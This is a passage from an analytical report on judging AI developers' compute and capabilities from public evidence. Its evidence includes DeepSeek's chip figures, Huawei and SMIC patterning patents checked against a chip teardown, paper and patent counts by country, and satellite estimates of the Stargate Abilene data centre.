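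In a DeepSeek paper, Zhao and colleagues write that the network behind V3 could have connected 16,384 chips, about eight times as many as the company installed. They attribute the smaller number, just over two thousand, to "policy and regulatory constraints". They describe only one network, though, and DeepSeek may have had others.

A leak in July 2026 produced more specific figures. DeepSeek had raised 50 billion yuan that spring in its first external funding round, 40% of it from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who also spent four hours in an online meeting with the investors. A PDF that purported to be the transcript of that meeting then spread across the Chinese internet, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. In it, Liang supposedly says DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. He supposedly adds that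 Huawei has allocated it 16,000 chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B series, according to a summary in the Spanish newspaper OKdiario, *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*.

DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, but there are good reasons to think it comes from a real meeting. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that the company suspended its second round of fundraising days after the remarks went viral. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cites two people for a similar account, in which Liang told investors he wanted to train on more Chinese chips and expected Huawei to start delivering suitable ones as early as the fourth quarter. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*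 also draws on minutes of the meeting, but these may come from the same document, in which case they add little evidence.

None of this confirms the figure of 20,000. Even if Liang said it, he was asking for money at the time, and a founder doing that may stress how short of chips he is or how many he has obtained. He also had reason to be careful about Nvidia chips that American rules restrict. The phrase "equivalent to the H series" is vague, because the chips in that series differ greatly in speed.

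Some of the transcript's technical claims are consistent with calculation. According to the transcript, Liang said that a model with 800 billion active parameters would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If DeepSeek trained the model on as much text as it used for V4-Pro, the rule gives 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 GB300s could in theory do 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about five days, so training this model would take about a month at that rate. The claim is therefore plausible, which is slight evidence that the transcript is genuine, though a competent forger could have done the same calculation.

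Cunningham finds a ratio of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip reasonable for inference, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. For training a frontier model, he puts the ratio at eight to ten Huawei chips per Nvidia chip, which would make the 16,000 Huawei chips equivalent to between 1,600 and 2,000 of Nvidia's. He thinks they could handle DeepSeek's current user requests and much of its post-training. He finds no proof that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for V4's pre-training, and The Information's report that Huawei had yet to deliver its training chips makes that less likely.

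If the 20,000 figure is roughly right, people who said in January 2025 that V3's cluster was a small part of DeepSeek's hardware were probably correct. The figure gives less support to Patel's 50,000, which was more than twice as high and more than a year earlier. Both could still be true if many of his 50,000 were the slower Hopper chips that Nvidia made for China. Either way, DeepSeek had little compute by American standards. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, had the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s.

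### One run among many

A detailed report reveals a great deal about one training run and its methods, but hardly anything about how many chips the developer has. For example, at the speed V3's chips reached, V4-Pro's pre-training would take 7.9 million H800 hours, which is 160 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips or 16 days on a fleet of 20,000. Both are possible and consistent with the V4 report.

The difference matters to a rival or a government because the larger fleet could repeat the run about twenty times in a year, or spend most of that year on experiments and abandoned models that never appear in a paper.

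Technical reports also contain little information about what a developer will release next. The V3 report was a partial exception, because it named R1 as V3's teacher model a few weeks before DeepSeek published the R1 paper in January 2025. Readers could tell that DeepSeek was well advanced with reasoning models, but they could not calculate how much compute R1 had taken to train.

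## Reading individual patents: Huawei, SiCarrier and advanced chips without the newest machines

A technical report comes out when a model is finished, but a patent application can come earlier, because in most countries an inventor who publishes an invention before filing loses the right to patent it. Outsiders can therefore learn of the work before there is a product to buy and take apart.

### What an application discloses, and when

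A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for up to 20 years after filing. In exchange, the applicant has to describe the invention fully enough for a skilled person in the same field to carry it out. An engineer can patent a way of making chips without having made any, and does not have to disclose what the method costs or how often it fails.

Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the first filing, whether or not they have decided to grant the patent. An inventor who files in one country has 12 months to file in others and keep the original date, and the other six months give the offices time to prepare. An applicant who withdraws before publication can keep the method secret. Once the application is published, competitors can see what it claims before they spend years on the same idea.

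Some patents appear much sooner. Researchers at Shandong University filed *一种半导体器件及其制造方法* (2024), or "A semiconductor device and its manufacturing method", on 29 November 2023. China's patent office published and granted it three months later, on 1 March 2024.

Other applications are published later or never. In the United States, an applicant who promises not to file in countries with the 18-month rule can ask the patent office not to publish the application unless it grants the patent. Governments can also order secrecy when they think publication would harm national security, as Britain did at Szilard's request in the 1930s. A company can also keep its method as a trade secret instead of filing, which avoids disclosure but gives no protection against a rival who works out the same method independently.

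### Four lines from one

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, designs its own phone and AI chips, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures many of them. To make a chip, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, or mask, onto a coated disc of silicon. The light changes the coating, and engineers etch the pattern into the material underneath. Shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and export controls forbid their sale to China, so Chinese chipmakers have to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nm.

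Engineers measure how fine a pattern is by its pitch, the distance from one line to the same point on the next. The smallest pitch that a machine can print in one exposure is about

wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture),

where the numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The best DUV machines have an aperture of 1.35, so their limit is 193 ÷ 2.7, or about 71 nm.

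Self-aligned patterning gets below this limit. Engineers print a set of lines, coat the sides of each with another material, and remove the original lines, leaving two coatings for every line. Asia Times (2024) compares this to planting a new tree on either side of every tree in a wood and then felling the old ones. Doing it twice gives four lines for each original and is called self-aligned quadruple patterning. The theoretical limit falls to about 36 nm after one round and 18 nm after two.

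The result is a field of long parallel lines, but the wires of a circuit have to start and stop. Engineers need extra masks to cut the lines, and each mask adds cost and another chance of misalignment. SiCarrier, a state-backed toolmaker in Shenzhen that works with Huawei, tried to use fewer masks. According to Chen's *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, the company's method cuts the first set of coatings before adding the second, unlike the classical method. One mask prints the original lines, one makes the cuts, and one blocks the places where later etching should leave a break. In Chen's example, which uses the 28 nm pitch he expects for a 5 nm chip, three masks are enough if designers don't place the breaks too close together.

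Names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" refer to generations of manufacturing process and not to any measured part of the chip.

### What analysts inferred in 2024

Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Tests Brute-Force Method for Making More Advanced Chips* (2024) drew wide attention to the filings on 22 March, the day China's patent office published Huawei's application. SiCarrier had received its patent in late 2023, according to the full Bloomberg article, which TechCentral reprinted. SiCarrier claimed its method could meet some of the technical thresholds for 5 nm chips without EUV machines, and at lower cost.

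The filing dates are less clear. Asia Times, citing Bloomberg, says SiCarrier filed in September 2021, but the article TechCentral reprinted does not give that date. An application filed then would normally have been public by March 2023. If the date is right, someone who regularly searched the Chinese register might have found the application a year before newspapers reported it.

Most analysts took the patents to mean that China was preparing to make 5 nm chips. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to analyse them, thought quadruple patterning was good enough to make 5 nm chips, although China would still need EUV machines in the long run. Analysts at Citigroup expected Chinese chipmakers to buy more etching machines, since each round of patterning needs more etching. A later Tom's Hardware article, *Huawei patent reveals 3nm-class process technology plans*, went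 further and concluded that Huawei was planning a process two generations beyond 7 nm.

Others doubted that the method would work in a factory. Quadruple patterning was popular in the 2010s, before EUV machines arrived, and Intel had trouble using it to mass-produce its 10 nm chips, as Bits&Chips pointed out. A Beijing-based writer quoted by Asia Times thought the method was much harder than it sounded, but still expected Huawei to succeed.

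### What the microscope found

The test was the Kirin 9030, a processor that SMIC makes for Huawei's Mate 80 phones using a process it calls N+3. In June 2026 SemiAnalysis published a teardown, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The team cut thin slices through the chip and measured its features with an electron microscope.

The lowest layer of wiring has a pitch of 32.5 nm, which is too fine for double patterning on a DUV machine but consistent with quadruple patterning. The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, could be made with double patterning. The evidence from the transistors is less direct. Their fins, which are thin ridges of silicon, are about 32 nm apart in the processor cores, but an unusual form of double patterning could have produced that arrangement. The team therefore looked at memory cells on the same chip, where the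 fins repeat in a different order. A single printed pattern with a pitch of 128 nm, divided by four, explained both arrangements.

So analysts knew some 20 months before the phone came out that China's chip industry was pursuing quadruple patterning, but they were less accurate about 5 nm. The table compares transistor densities using Ahmad and Wagner's measure.

| Process | Millions of transistors per square millimetre |
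|---|---|
| TSMC N6, an improved 7 nm process | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 |
| Possible SMIC N+4, which Ahmad and Wagner put level with TSMC's 5 nm process | 137.8 |

N+3 therefore has about 82% of the density of a 5 nm process from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* also finds N+3 significantly less dense than commercial 5 nm chips. The 3 nm reading looks even less plausible, because Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade.

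The teardown also can't connect the chip to a particular patent. Its measurements fit the classical method, which is decades old, so SMIC may have used none of SiCarrier's ideas. The patents were probably weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. China could not buy EUV machines, and quadruple patterning was the best-known way to work without them, so a well-informed observer would have expected Chinese engineers to be working on it even without seeing the patents.

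### From one working chip to a million

A teardown proves that a factory made at least one working chip. It does not reveal the yield, which is the share of dies (the pieces of silicon that the factory cuts from each disc) that work. A chipmaker with a low yield can still fill the shops with an expensive phone, but AI chips are much larger, and larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a die, then

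yield = e<sup>−(defects per cm² × die area in cm²)</sup>.

The table applies the formula to approximate die sizes from Epoch AI and from Ahmad and Wagner. The two defect rates are invented.

| Die | Area | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.3 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 (phone) | 140 mm² | 87% | 66% |
| Ascend 950 (AI), each of two | 400 mm² | 67% | 30% |
| Ascend 910C (AI), each of two | 665 mm² | 51% | 14% |

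At the higher defect rate, a factory could sell two-thirds of its phone dies but would have to throw away six of every seven 910C dies. Real factories do somewhat better because they can switch off the faulty part of a chip and sell the rest. Even so, an observer cannot assume that a process good enough for phone chips is good enough for AI chips.

Huawei's choices suggest that yield is a problem. The Ascend 950, its main AI chip for 2026, has much smaller dies than the 910C of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks this is probably because SMIC can make more working chips that way. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, quoted by 3DTested, expects N+3 to have "significant yield challenges" because its wires are so close together. Both judgements are inferences from the chips' design rather than counts of failed dies.

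Huawei built earlier AI chips with foreign parts it had stockpiled and smuggled. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found dies made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and a reader of the patents could easily have taken that volume as evidence that SMIC had solved its manufacturing problems.

The Ascend 950 is a better test because SMIC makes its dies with N+3. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.07 million 950s in 2026, along with 430,000 more 910Cs. Each 950 has two dies, so SMIC would have to supply about 2.1 million working dies. If it does, N+3 works at volume, whatever the yield. But the estimate is based largely on how much memory Huawei can get, so it is not independent evidence that SMIC can make the dies.

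Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total output for 2026 at 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The main obstacle to Huawei's production that year is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. Someone who followed only the patterning patents would have missed this shortage.

### Why AI developers have less reason to file

Anyone can buy a Huawei phone, slice up its processor and measure the pitch of the wires. Huawei and SMIC can't expect to hide the pitch for long, so they give up little by describing the wires in a patent. They can also slice up a competitor's chip to find out whether it copies their design.

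Developers train models inside their own data centres, and even someone who downloads a finished model cannot tell from it how the developer chose the training data or in what order it used them. A patent would disclose the training method to every rival, and the owner would struggle to prove that any of them had used it, so it is usually better to keep the method secret. Product features are easier to protect with patents because they are visible to users, so the owner can check whether a rival has copied them.

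Google patented its transformer design, first filing in May 2017, and its researchers published their paper in June. The application did not become public until November 2018, so a rival who relied on patents would have learned about the transformer 17 months later than one who read papers. By that November, OpenAI had already built its first GPT model from the design in the paper.

OpenAI's patent *Schema-based integration of external APIs with natural language applications* covers a way for a language model to use outside software. OpenAI filed it in March 2023, the month it announced ChatGPT plugins, which did this. The patent became public when the US patent office granted it in March 2024, the month OpenAI began to shut the plugins down, so it was useless for predicting the product.

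A search that finds no patents under a developer's name is weak evidence too. Recent applications may still be unpublished, and a company can file through an affiliate, such as High-Flyer in DeepSeek's case. A developer may also prefer to publish its methods rather than patent them. DeepSeek describes its methods in technical reports, which makes it hard for anyone else to patent them later and saves DeepSeek the expense of doing so itself.

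### What 18 months costs

SMIC filed another application on quadruple patterning in October 2024. Chen discusses the published version, which has a 2026 US publication number, in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*. The application describes a chip with some areas made by quadruple patterning, at a pitch as fine as 24 nm, and others made by a more flexible double-exposure method. Chen notes that a simpler method would give the same result but would be too mundane to patent. A factory might well prefer the simpler method, in which case the application would be a poor guide to what SMIC does.

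The age of the filing matters less. Judging by Ahmad and Wagner's cell dimensions, SMIC's density rose by about 22% between the process in Huawei's phones of late 2023 and the one in its phones of late 2025. At that rate it would rise by about 16% in 18 months, so an observer who reads a chipmaking patent when it comes out is not far behind.

AI moves much faster. If some measure of ability doubles every four months, there are 4.5 doublings in 18 months, and

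2<sup>18/4</sup> = 2<sup>4.5</sup> ≈ 23.

A developer whose system could complete one-hour tasks on the day of filing would have one that could complete 23-hour tasks by the time the application was published. Even if task length doubled only every eight months, it would grow almost fivefold over that period. A newly published patent on an AI method can establish when a company had an idea, but it is a very poor guide to what the company's systems can do now.

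## Counting papers and patents to rank countries and companies

One patent shows what a few engineers were working on, but many governments and newspapers count papers and patents to answer broader questions, such as whether China or the United States is ahead in AI. China is far ahead in some of these counts and behind in others, depending on what the analyst counts.

### Choosing the works and assigning them to countries

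An analyst first has to decide which papers and patents are about AI. For its yearly AI Index, Stanford HAI takes English-language papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and uses a program to compare each title and abstract with a list of 15,000 computer science topics. Stanford HAI found about 258,000 AI papers for 2024. Only 13% were labelled "generative AI", which covers systems that produce text, images or other content, including the chatbots that the leading developers sell. Computer vision, the analysis of images, was more than three times as common.

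AI patents are just as mixed. Stanford HAI's examples include a system that predicts natural hazards and maps threatened infrastructure, and a headset that redraws the wearer's surroundings from camera images. Each counts the same as Google's transformer patent in the total.

Analysts next assign each work to a country. Stanford HAI looks up where each paper's authors work and gives every country involved one full count, so a paper by two authors in the United States and one in China counts once for each country. Other analysts use fractional counting, which divides each paper among its countries. The choice can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, country A writes 60 papers alone, while country B writes 30 alone and 40 more that it shares equally with one other country. Full counting puts B ahead by 70 to 60, and fractional counting puts A ahead by 60 to 50.

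Many papers are not assigned to a country because OpenAlex has no record of where their authors work. Their share jumped to 39.3% in 2024, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the records. The American share of papers fell by three percentage points that year, which may be partly due to missing affiliations. China's lead over the United States is probably real. China had 17.8% of all papers and the United States 7.3%, so the United States would match China only if more than a quarter of the papers with no country were American and none were Chinese.

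Analysts who count patents must also choose whether to count applications, grants or families. Anyone can file an application, whereas a grant normally means an examiner has accepted the invention as new. An inventor who wants protection in three countries may file three applications and receive three grants. To count each invention once, analysts group all the filings that cover it into one patent family.

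Counts of AI patents differ widely. Stanford HAI counts 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024. In *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and similar rights, counts more than 435,000 AI patent families published in 2025. The years are different, but most of the gap probably comes from WIPO's broader definition of AI and its inclusion of applications that no office has granted yet.

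### How the ranking changes

The table shows China and the United States on six of Stanford HAI's measures.

| Measure | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 |
| Share of citations to AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | 1.6 |
| Papers among the year's 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 | 0.9 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | 6.2 |
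| AI patents granted per 100,000 people, 2024 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Share of citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% | 0.6 |

China gets six times as many AI patents as the United States, but later inventors cite American patents far more. Both findings come from the same chapter of the same report, so a writer could alarm or reassure American readers by quoting only one of them.

The total number of papers is a particularly odd guide to which countries are at the frontier of AI. The United States ranks slightly behind India, which has 7.6% of all papers, but it has 46 of the 100 most cited papers of 2024, while India has four.

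The American lead in highly cited papers is shrinking. In 2021 the United States had 64 of the top 100 and China had 33. Whether the United States still led in 2024 depends partly on whether Hong Kong is counted with China. Stanford HAI lists them separately, with 41 papers for mainland China and 15 for Hong Kong. A paper with authors in both places counts for each, so their combined total is between 41 and 56. The 2024 list may also change as recent papers gather citations.

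Patent rankings depend heavily on whether the analyst counts only inventions that were also filed abroad. A company that pays to file in several countries presumably thinks the invention is worth the money. WIPO counts more than 56,000 generative AI patent families published in 2024 and 2025. Inventors in China produced over 43,000 of them, or about three-quarters. But only about 9% of the 2025 families had been published in two or more jurisdictions, and Chinese applicants typically file most of their patents only at home. Some recent families will be extended abroad later, because applicants often file at home first.

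China's share of patent applications across all technologies depends on which applications are counted. China accounted for 1.8 million of the world's 3.7 million applications in 2024, or 49%, according to China Daily's *China Again World's Top Patent Filer* (2025). Its share is smaller under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an inventor file one international application and decide later in which countries to seek a patent. WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026) reports that China's patent office received 78,648 of the roughly 275,900 such applications in 2025, or 29%.

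### What distorts the counts

For about two decades, local governments in China paid some or all of the cost of patenting. Companies could also use patents to qualify for a lower tax rate as high-technology enterprises. Under such schemes, a company can gain by filing even if the invention is worthless. In 2021, China's patent office told local governments to stop paying for applications by the middle of that year and for granted patents by 2025. The national plan for 2021 to 2025 still included a patent target, but it counted only "high-value" patents.

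These payments can't explain all of China's lead. Patent applications are usually published 18 months after they are first filed, so most generative AI patent families published in 2024 and 2025 were first filed after mid-2022, when payments for applications should have stopped. Inventors in China still produced about three-quarters of them. Tax breaks, targets and payments for granted patents may have contributed, and so may the large number of engineers working on AI in China.

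A single company can also distort a ranking. SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment group, now owns the most generative AI patent families, with 2,985. It filed virtually all of them in 2023, and they became public in 2025. WIPO links the surge to SoftBank's broad move into AI, but its founder's enthusiasm for inventing may also have contributed. Masayoshi Son claimed to have produced the equivalent of 2.6 inventions a day for eight months and set up five offices to file the patents, according to TelecomTV's *In the quest for AI immortality, Son also rises*. He thought that one or two "smash hits" in every hundred would pay for everything. At that rate, 2,985 families would contain 30 to 60 very valuable inventions. SoftBank's filings probably also account for much of the growth in Japan's generative AI patenting, which WIPO puts at 210% a year.

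Counting citations is meant to correct for worthless patents. Stanford HAI finds that 44% of Chinese AI patents remain uncited, compared with 19% of American ones. If those rates applied to the patents granted in 2024, about 55,000 Chinese patents would eventually be cited, still more than four times the American total of about 13,000.

Citation counts are also biased, because inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country. American applicants also have a legal duty to disclose the relevant earlier work they know about, which lengthens their citation lists. The American share of 51.9% therefore partly reflects Americans citing other Americans. American filings frequently cite Chinese patents, far more often than Chinese filings cite American ones, so an analyst who looked only at citations between the two countries would put China ahead. Stanford HAI also notes that researchers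 have questioned whether citations measure a patent's technical importance at all.

Paper counts have a different problem because companies now withhold much of their research. Companies working alone wrote 19 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 for 2024. Yet industry produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. A ranking based on papers therefore mainly covers universities, which build few of the models that people want to know about.

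### The case for counting

The people who publish these counts generally know their limits. Stanford HAI accepts that the number of papers does not measure their quality, but defends the count as a consistent way to follow research from year to year. This is reasonable as long as the database keeps recording papers in the same way, because a count that always misses a third of Chinese papers will still double when their number doubles. The jump in papers with no country recorded shows that the database is not always consistent.

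Counts of papers and patents show the direction of research better than they rank countries and companies. In 2025, inventors published 14,100 patent families on large language models and 5,200 on generative adversarial networks, an older technique in which one network makes fake images and another tries to spot them. WIPO correctly concludes that language models have become the dominant type of model, but anyone who used ChatGPT in early 2023 could have guessed this. The patents came too late to predict ChatGPT's release. The release was a good predictor of the patents, and in 2024 WIPO correctly forecast that a wave of them would follow.

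The method is more useful for developments that get less publicity. State Grid, China's giant electricity company, published 853 of its 1,144 generative AI patent families in 2024 and 2025, and WIPO thinks it is using the technology to run its network and plan maintenance. Denmark's AI patents overlap less with those of China and the United States than any other country's in Stanford HAI's comparison, because so many concern wind power. These findings show where people are applying AI, though they are little help in judging who has the best model.

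Defenders also argue that counts measure a country's research base. A country that produces hundreds of thousands of papers must have many researchers, and companies can hire them or their students. One test is to take a company with a strong model and find out where its researchers trained.

### Following DeepSeek's authors

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025) traces where DeepSeek's researchers have studied and worked. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, who worked with the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, collected the names of all 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers from January 2024 to early 2025, including the reports on V3 and R1. They looked each person up in OpenAlex and found profiles for 211 and a record of employers or universities for 201. From these records they reconstructed each person's moves between institutions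 and countries.

Of the 201 researchers, 197 had been affiliated with an institution in China at some point, and 111 had never had an affiliation anywhere else. Forty-nine had spent time at an American institution, most of them for only a year. Nineteen of the 49 started in China, went abroad and returned, and only seven moved from China to the United States and stayed. At the time of the study, 171 of the 201 were in China and 15 were in the United States. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can now train leading AI researchers largely on its own.

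In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added the reports on V3.2 and V4.

| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

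The main finding held up with a much larger group. The update reports that most of its findings have sharpened, but the share of authors with American experience rose and the share with purely Chinese careers fell slightly. The data were also less complete, with no known affiliation for about 10% of authors in the first study and 24% in the second. If the missing authors are mostly recent graduates with few publications, as those missing from the first study seemed to be, the true share with purely Chinese careers is probably higher than 54%.

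The individual records need more caution than the totals. The American institutions in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer, a fuel-cell manufacturer and a cancer centre, which are surprising places for language-model researchers to have worked. The catalogue likely merged different people who share common Chinese names. One supposed DeepSeek author, Minghua Zhang, is recorded as spending more than a decade at Stony Brook University in New York, where an atmospheric scientist of the same name works. The study also records DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although the usual account is that he studied at Zhejiang University and built his hedge fund in Hangzhou. Zegart and Johnston do not report checking the matches by hand.

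Such errors probably lead the study to understate its main finding, because merging a DeepSeek engineer's record with that of a stranger in Boston gives the engineer an American career he never had. Merging also adds the stranger's papers and citations, which weakens the study's conclusion that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press had claimed.

That second conclusion was weakly supported anyway. Zegart and Johnston argued that many of DeepSeek's central researchers were better published and more consistently cited than the 265 people credited on the report for OpenAI's o1 model. The 31 researchers who had worked on all five DeepSeek papers did have a higher median citation count, 501 against 338 for OpenAI. But this compares DeepSeek's most regular contributors with everyone on OpenAI's list. The median for all of DeepSeek's authors was 249, lower than OpenAI's.

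The rise to 681 by 2026 is not good evidence of growing experience either. The Hoover Institution acknowledges that the rise partly reflects how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's work. The R1 paper has about 200 authors, and each new citation to it adds one to every author's citation count.

Author lists can also show who has left a company. DeepSeek marks former staff in the contributor lists of its reports, which is presumably the basis for TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026). A rival can use such a list to decide whom to recruit, and a government can use it to see whether its visa policies are driving researchers away. This is a more practical use of papers than counting them, but it only works while companies keep publishing the names.

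### Have counts predicted the strongest models?

Patent counts are a poor guide to which companies lead in AI. WIPO's *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025* ranks the ten largest patent owners as SoftBank, Tencent, Ping An, Baidu, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, State Grid, Google's parent Alphabet, Zhejiang University, Microsoft and IBM. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing, while the insurer Ping An and the electricity company State Grid rank above Alphabet. SoftBank's close connection to frontier AI comes from its investment in OpenAI, not from its patents.

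Counts of highly cited papers are a somewhat better guide to the leading AI developers. Google and Stanford University shared first place in 2024, with seven of the 100 most cited papers each, and Google DeepMind had one of the strongest models at the end of 2025. Microsoft, Tencent, Amazon and Baidu are also among the 15 organisations that Stanford HAI charts, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not, so the chart includes only one of the three leading American developers.

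The case for using counts is stronger for countries than for companies. The two countries with the most highly cited papers also dominate the production of notable models. According to Stanford HAI, the United States produced 59 of these models in 2025 and China produced 35, or about 0.6 times as many. The ratio for citations to AI patents is almost exactly the same, but this match is weak evidence that the measure is reliable. Any measure has an even chance of putting two countries in the right order by luck, and four of the six measures in the table above get the order wrong.

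It is fairer to judge these counts by what an observer could have predicted from them at the time. Tencent, Ping An and Baidu topped WIPO's earlier ranking, published in 2024 with data up to the end of 2023. Anyone who used it to decide which Chinese companies to watch would have missed DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models appeared within months. The number of highly cited papers would not have helped much either. China had 34 in both 2022 and 2023, and the rise to 41 in 2024 became visible only after other researchers had time to cite those papers.

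DeepSeek's own papers would hardly have registered in any count. Zegart and Johnston treated the five papers as the company's entire published research. They overlooked several others, such as its work on mathematical reasoning, but even the full list was tiny next to the 258,000 AI papers published in 2024. One of the five, the May 2024 report on DeepSeek-V2, described a model that outperformed the company's previous one and cost 42.5% less to train. The model used the same basic design that later made V3 cheap, so reading that one paper would have given an analyst more warning of V3 than counting all the rest.

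## From a satellite picture to an estimate of compute: Stargate Abilene

Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment that chips need, so we can use their images to estimate how many chips a company has, which we can't do from counts of papers and patents. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is a good example because the companies involved have published figures to compare with the estimate.

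Crusoe, which began by mining bitcoin with waste gas from oilfields, broke ground at Abilene in June 2024. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The site's eight buildings cover four million square feet in total, according to Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024*. Each building has 103 MW of IT power and about 127,000 H100e, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the site's entry in Epoch AI's database of large data centres.

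### Finding a site and recognising it

Epoch AI starts its search for large data centres from company announcements, news, social media posts and other people's databases, since analysts seldom find one by scanning the map at random. It already had Abilene on an older list of large groups of AI chips. Its analysts also came across data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft while looking for the parts of Prometheus, Meta's site in New Albany, Ohio.

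Sometimes they know only the county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the area in Google Earth until they saw a large patch of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, the buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana.

The analysts often start with pictures from the European satellite Sentinel-2, which are free and frequent but too blurred to show much more than cleared land and new roofs. To count fans, they need images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. They buy these from companies such as Airbus, or pay for a satellite to take new ones.

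Unlike a warehouse or a factory, an AI data centre has cooling units, backup generators and a substation together. The cooling units stand around the building or on its roof and look like rectangular boxes with fans, or dark holes, on top. The generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along the side. The substation, where power arrives from the grid, is nearby. American substations usually look like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it, while Chinese ones are often inside a building.

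Other large users of electricity can look much the same. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. Ordinary data centres are even easier to confuse with AI ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' power use.

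The analysts therefore depend on news, permits and the owner's identity to decide whether a building is for AI, and they have made mistakes. Their estimate for Prometheus included five of Meta's ordinary data centres and a large tent. An industry expert then told them that the chips they had assigned to the five buildings were elsewhere and that the tent was not for AI. Removing all six reduced their estimate of the site's planned compute from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

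### From fans to megawatts

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, explained the next step in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The analysts want to know the power first, because they can work out both compute and cost from it. Cooling is a useful clue to power because the electricity turns into heat, so a building with equipment that can remove 100 MW of heat probably uses close to 100 MW.

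The analysts fitted their statistical model of cooling capacity to the specifications of hundreds of products. The details they take from a photograph include the number of fans, their diameter and each unit's floor space. The units at Abilene are air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each, and the analysts can estimate a chiller's capacity from its number of fans. They use a separate model for cooling towers.

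The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The analysts include a cooling overhead because the chillers also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. Without it, they would attribute that heat to computing. Total cooling capacity should therefore lie between a site's IT power and its total power.

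Much of the uncertainty comes from how the operator runs the equipment, since the same chiller removes more heat with its fans at full speed than at half speed. The manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction.

### From megawatts to H100e

To get from IT power to a number of chips, the analysts need to know how much power each chip accounts for:

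chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum listed on the data sheet for the chip alone. The server overhead covers the other parts of the server, such as ordinary processors and memory. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For the GB200 NVL72, the type of Nvidia cabinet at Abilene, the two overheads multiply to 1.74, so a 1,200-watt chip accounts for 2,088 watts of IT power.

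Two more formulas give the computing capacity:

performance = chip quantity × peak FLOP/s per chip

H100e = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>)

The estimate can easily be off by a factor of two. Nvidia usually advertises speeds "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips half of the numbers in a calculation. Most AI work doesn't use this mode, so the analysts halve the advertised figures. The product names are also confusing, because a GB200 is a module containing two B200 chips, and a GB200 NVL72 contains 36 such modules.

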